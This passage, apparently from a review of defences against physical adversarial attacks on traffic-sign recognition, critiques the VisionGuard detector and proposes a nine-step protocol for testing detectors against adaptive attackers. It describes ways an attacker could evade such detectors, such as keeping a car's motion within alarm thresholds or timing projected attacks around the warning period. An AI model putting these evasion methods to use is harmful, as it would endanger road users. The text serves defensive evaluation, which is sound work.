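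Han and colleagues argue that an adaptive attacker could not feasibly make an attack consistent enough to defeat VisionGuard, but they do not build a new attack to test this. They reviewed videos of nine earlier attacks and found that none worked without interruption. They also derived a bound in which the probability of fooling every frame falls exponentially with the number of frames.

This argument has two weaknesses. The bound multiplies the success probabilities of frames as if they were independent, although successive frames look much alike. More importantly, an attack doesn't have to succeed in every frame. Zimmer and colleagues' attack, for example, failed in only one of the 163 frames of their driving video, which would probably not make a car brake noticeably. They expect VisionGuard and similar defences to have limited effect on their attack, though they could not run the comparison.

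A perfectly consistent hiding attack would cause no irregular movement, because the car would drive smoothly past the sign as if it were not there. Han and colleagues acknowledge that VisionGuard would not work against an attack that kept the car's motion within the detector's thresholds.

The rest of their analysis varies VisionGuard's own settings. For each attack and scene, they varied the alarm thresholds over a range and counted errors in 20 harmless and 20 attacked runs. They also tried three lengths of warning period at each of two speeds, which gave detection rates of 95% to 100% and false alarm rates of 0% to 10%. The results therefore don't depend on one lucky setting, but the attacks stayed the same throughout, so these tests don't cover an attacker who adapts to the detector. Even for these attacks, a detector that misses about 14% could still catch 20 out of 20.

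VisionGuard's threat model also excludes moving or changing attacks from screens and projectors, as well as phantoms. The *SLAP* pattern in the campus test was printed on paper, not projected. Han and colleagues assume that the motion sensors are trustworthy, though they note that attackers can falsify satellite positioning. They concede that an attacker who knew the length of the warning period might be able to time a projected attack around it.

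Both systems make some attacks harder, but for any set of checks, some attacks can pass them all. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives the example of a robot that stays within its force and speed limits while carrying a cup to a place the attacker chose. A car that obeys a false 80 km/h sign may also drive smoothly.

### A test protocol

A reviewer could ask for the following before accepting that a detector works against adaptive attackers. The physical tests should take place on a closed site.

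1. **State what the attacker can do and know.** List the media, equipment and positions available to the attacker. Test all three levels of knowledge that Carlini and Wagner used.

2. **Explain why the attack needs the signature.** The developers should name the cheapest way they can think of to fool the recognition model without leaving the trace, and then try it. For the speckle detector, this means testing an incoherent lamp.

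3. **Attack the whole system in simulation.** The search should try to fool the recognition model and pass the detector at the same time, with full knowledge of both. It should start with a simple method and also target each component separately. Counting shapes or applying a fixed threshold gives no smooth score to follow, so the search may have to proceed by trial and error.

4. **Check that the search is strong enough.** Remove the physical limits and let the simulated attacker change any pixel by any amount. An attack on an image-only detector should then succeed almost every time, since the attacker could simply replace the sign with a clean picture of another one. If it fails, the search is too weak to reveal anything about the detector.

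5. **Restore the physical limits and build the best attacks.** Simulation can miss effects of the real camera and surface, in either direction. The developers should photograph the attacks at several distances and under several lighting conditions, with the detector's settings fixed beforehand.

6. **Try all four responses.** The report should cover weakening the trace, hiding it among harmless causes, imitating the expected measurement and changing the medium. For each one, it should give the cost to the attacker in success rate, range, equipment and visibility. If the developers consider a response infeasible, they should explain why and label this as an argument, not a test result.

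7. **Count the attacks that succeed completely.** The main result should be the share of approaches in which the model misreads the sign and the detector stays silent. In this invented example, the adaptive attacker fools the model less often but is far more dangerous:

| | Unaware attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Model misreads the sign | 95% | 60% |
| Detector flags the misread sign | 96% | 10% |
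| Misread and not flagged | 3.8% | 54% |

8. **Keep the same threshold for harmless scenes.** Lowering the threshold after an adaptive attack may catch that attack but also raise more false alarms. *Physical AI* likewise calls for tests on both adaptive attackers and harmless tasks. If the threshold changes, both tests have to be repeated on new data.

9. **Let someone else attack it.** The developers should release the code, thresholds and calibration images, and give a separate team a stated amount of time to defeat the detector. That team should report its failed attempts as well as its successes, so that readers can judge how hard it tried and where to look next.
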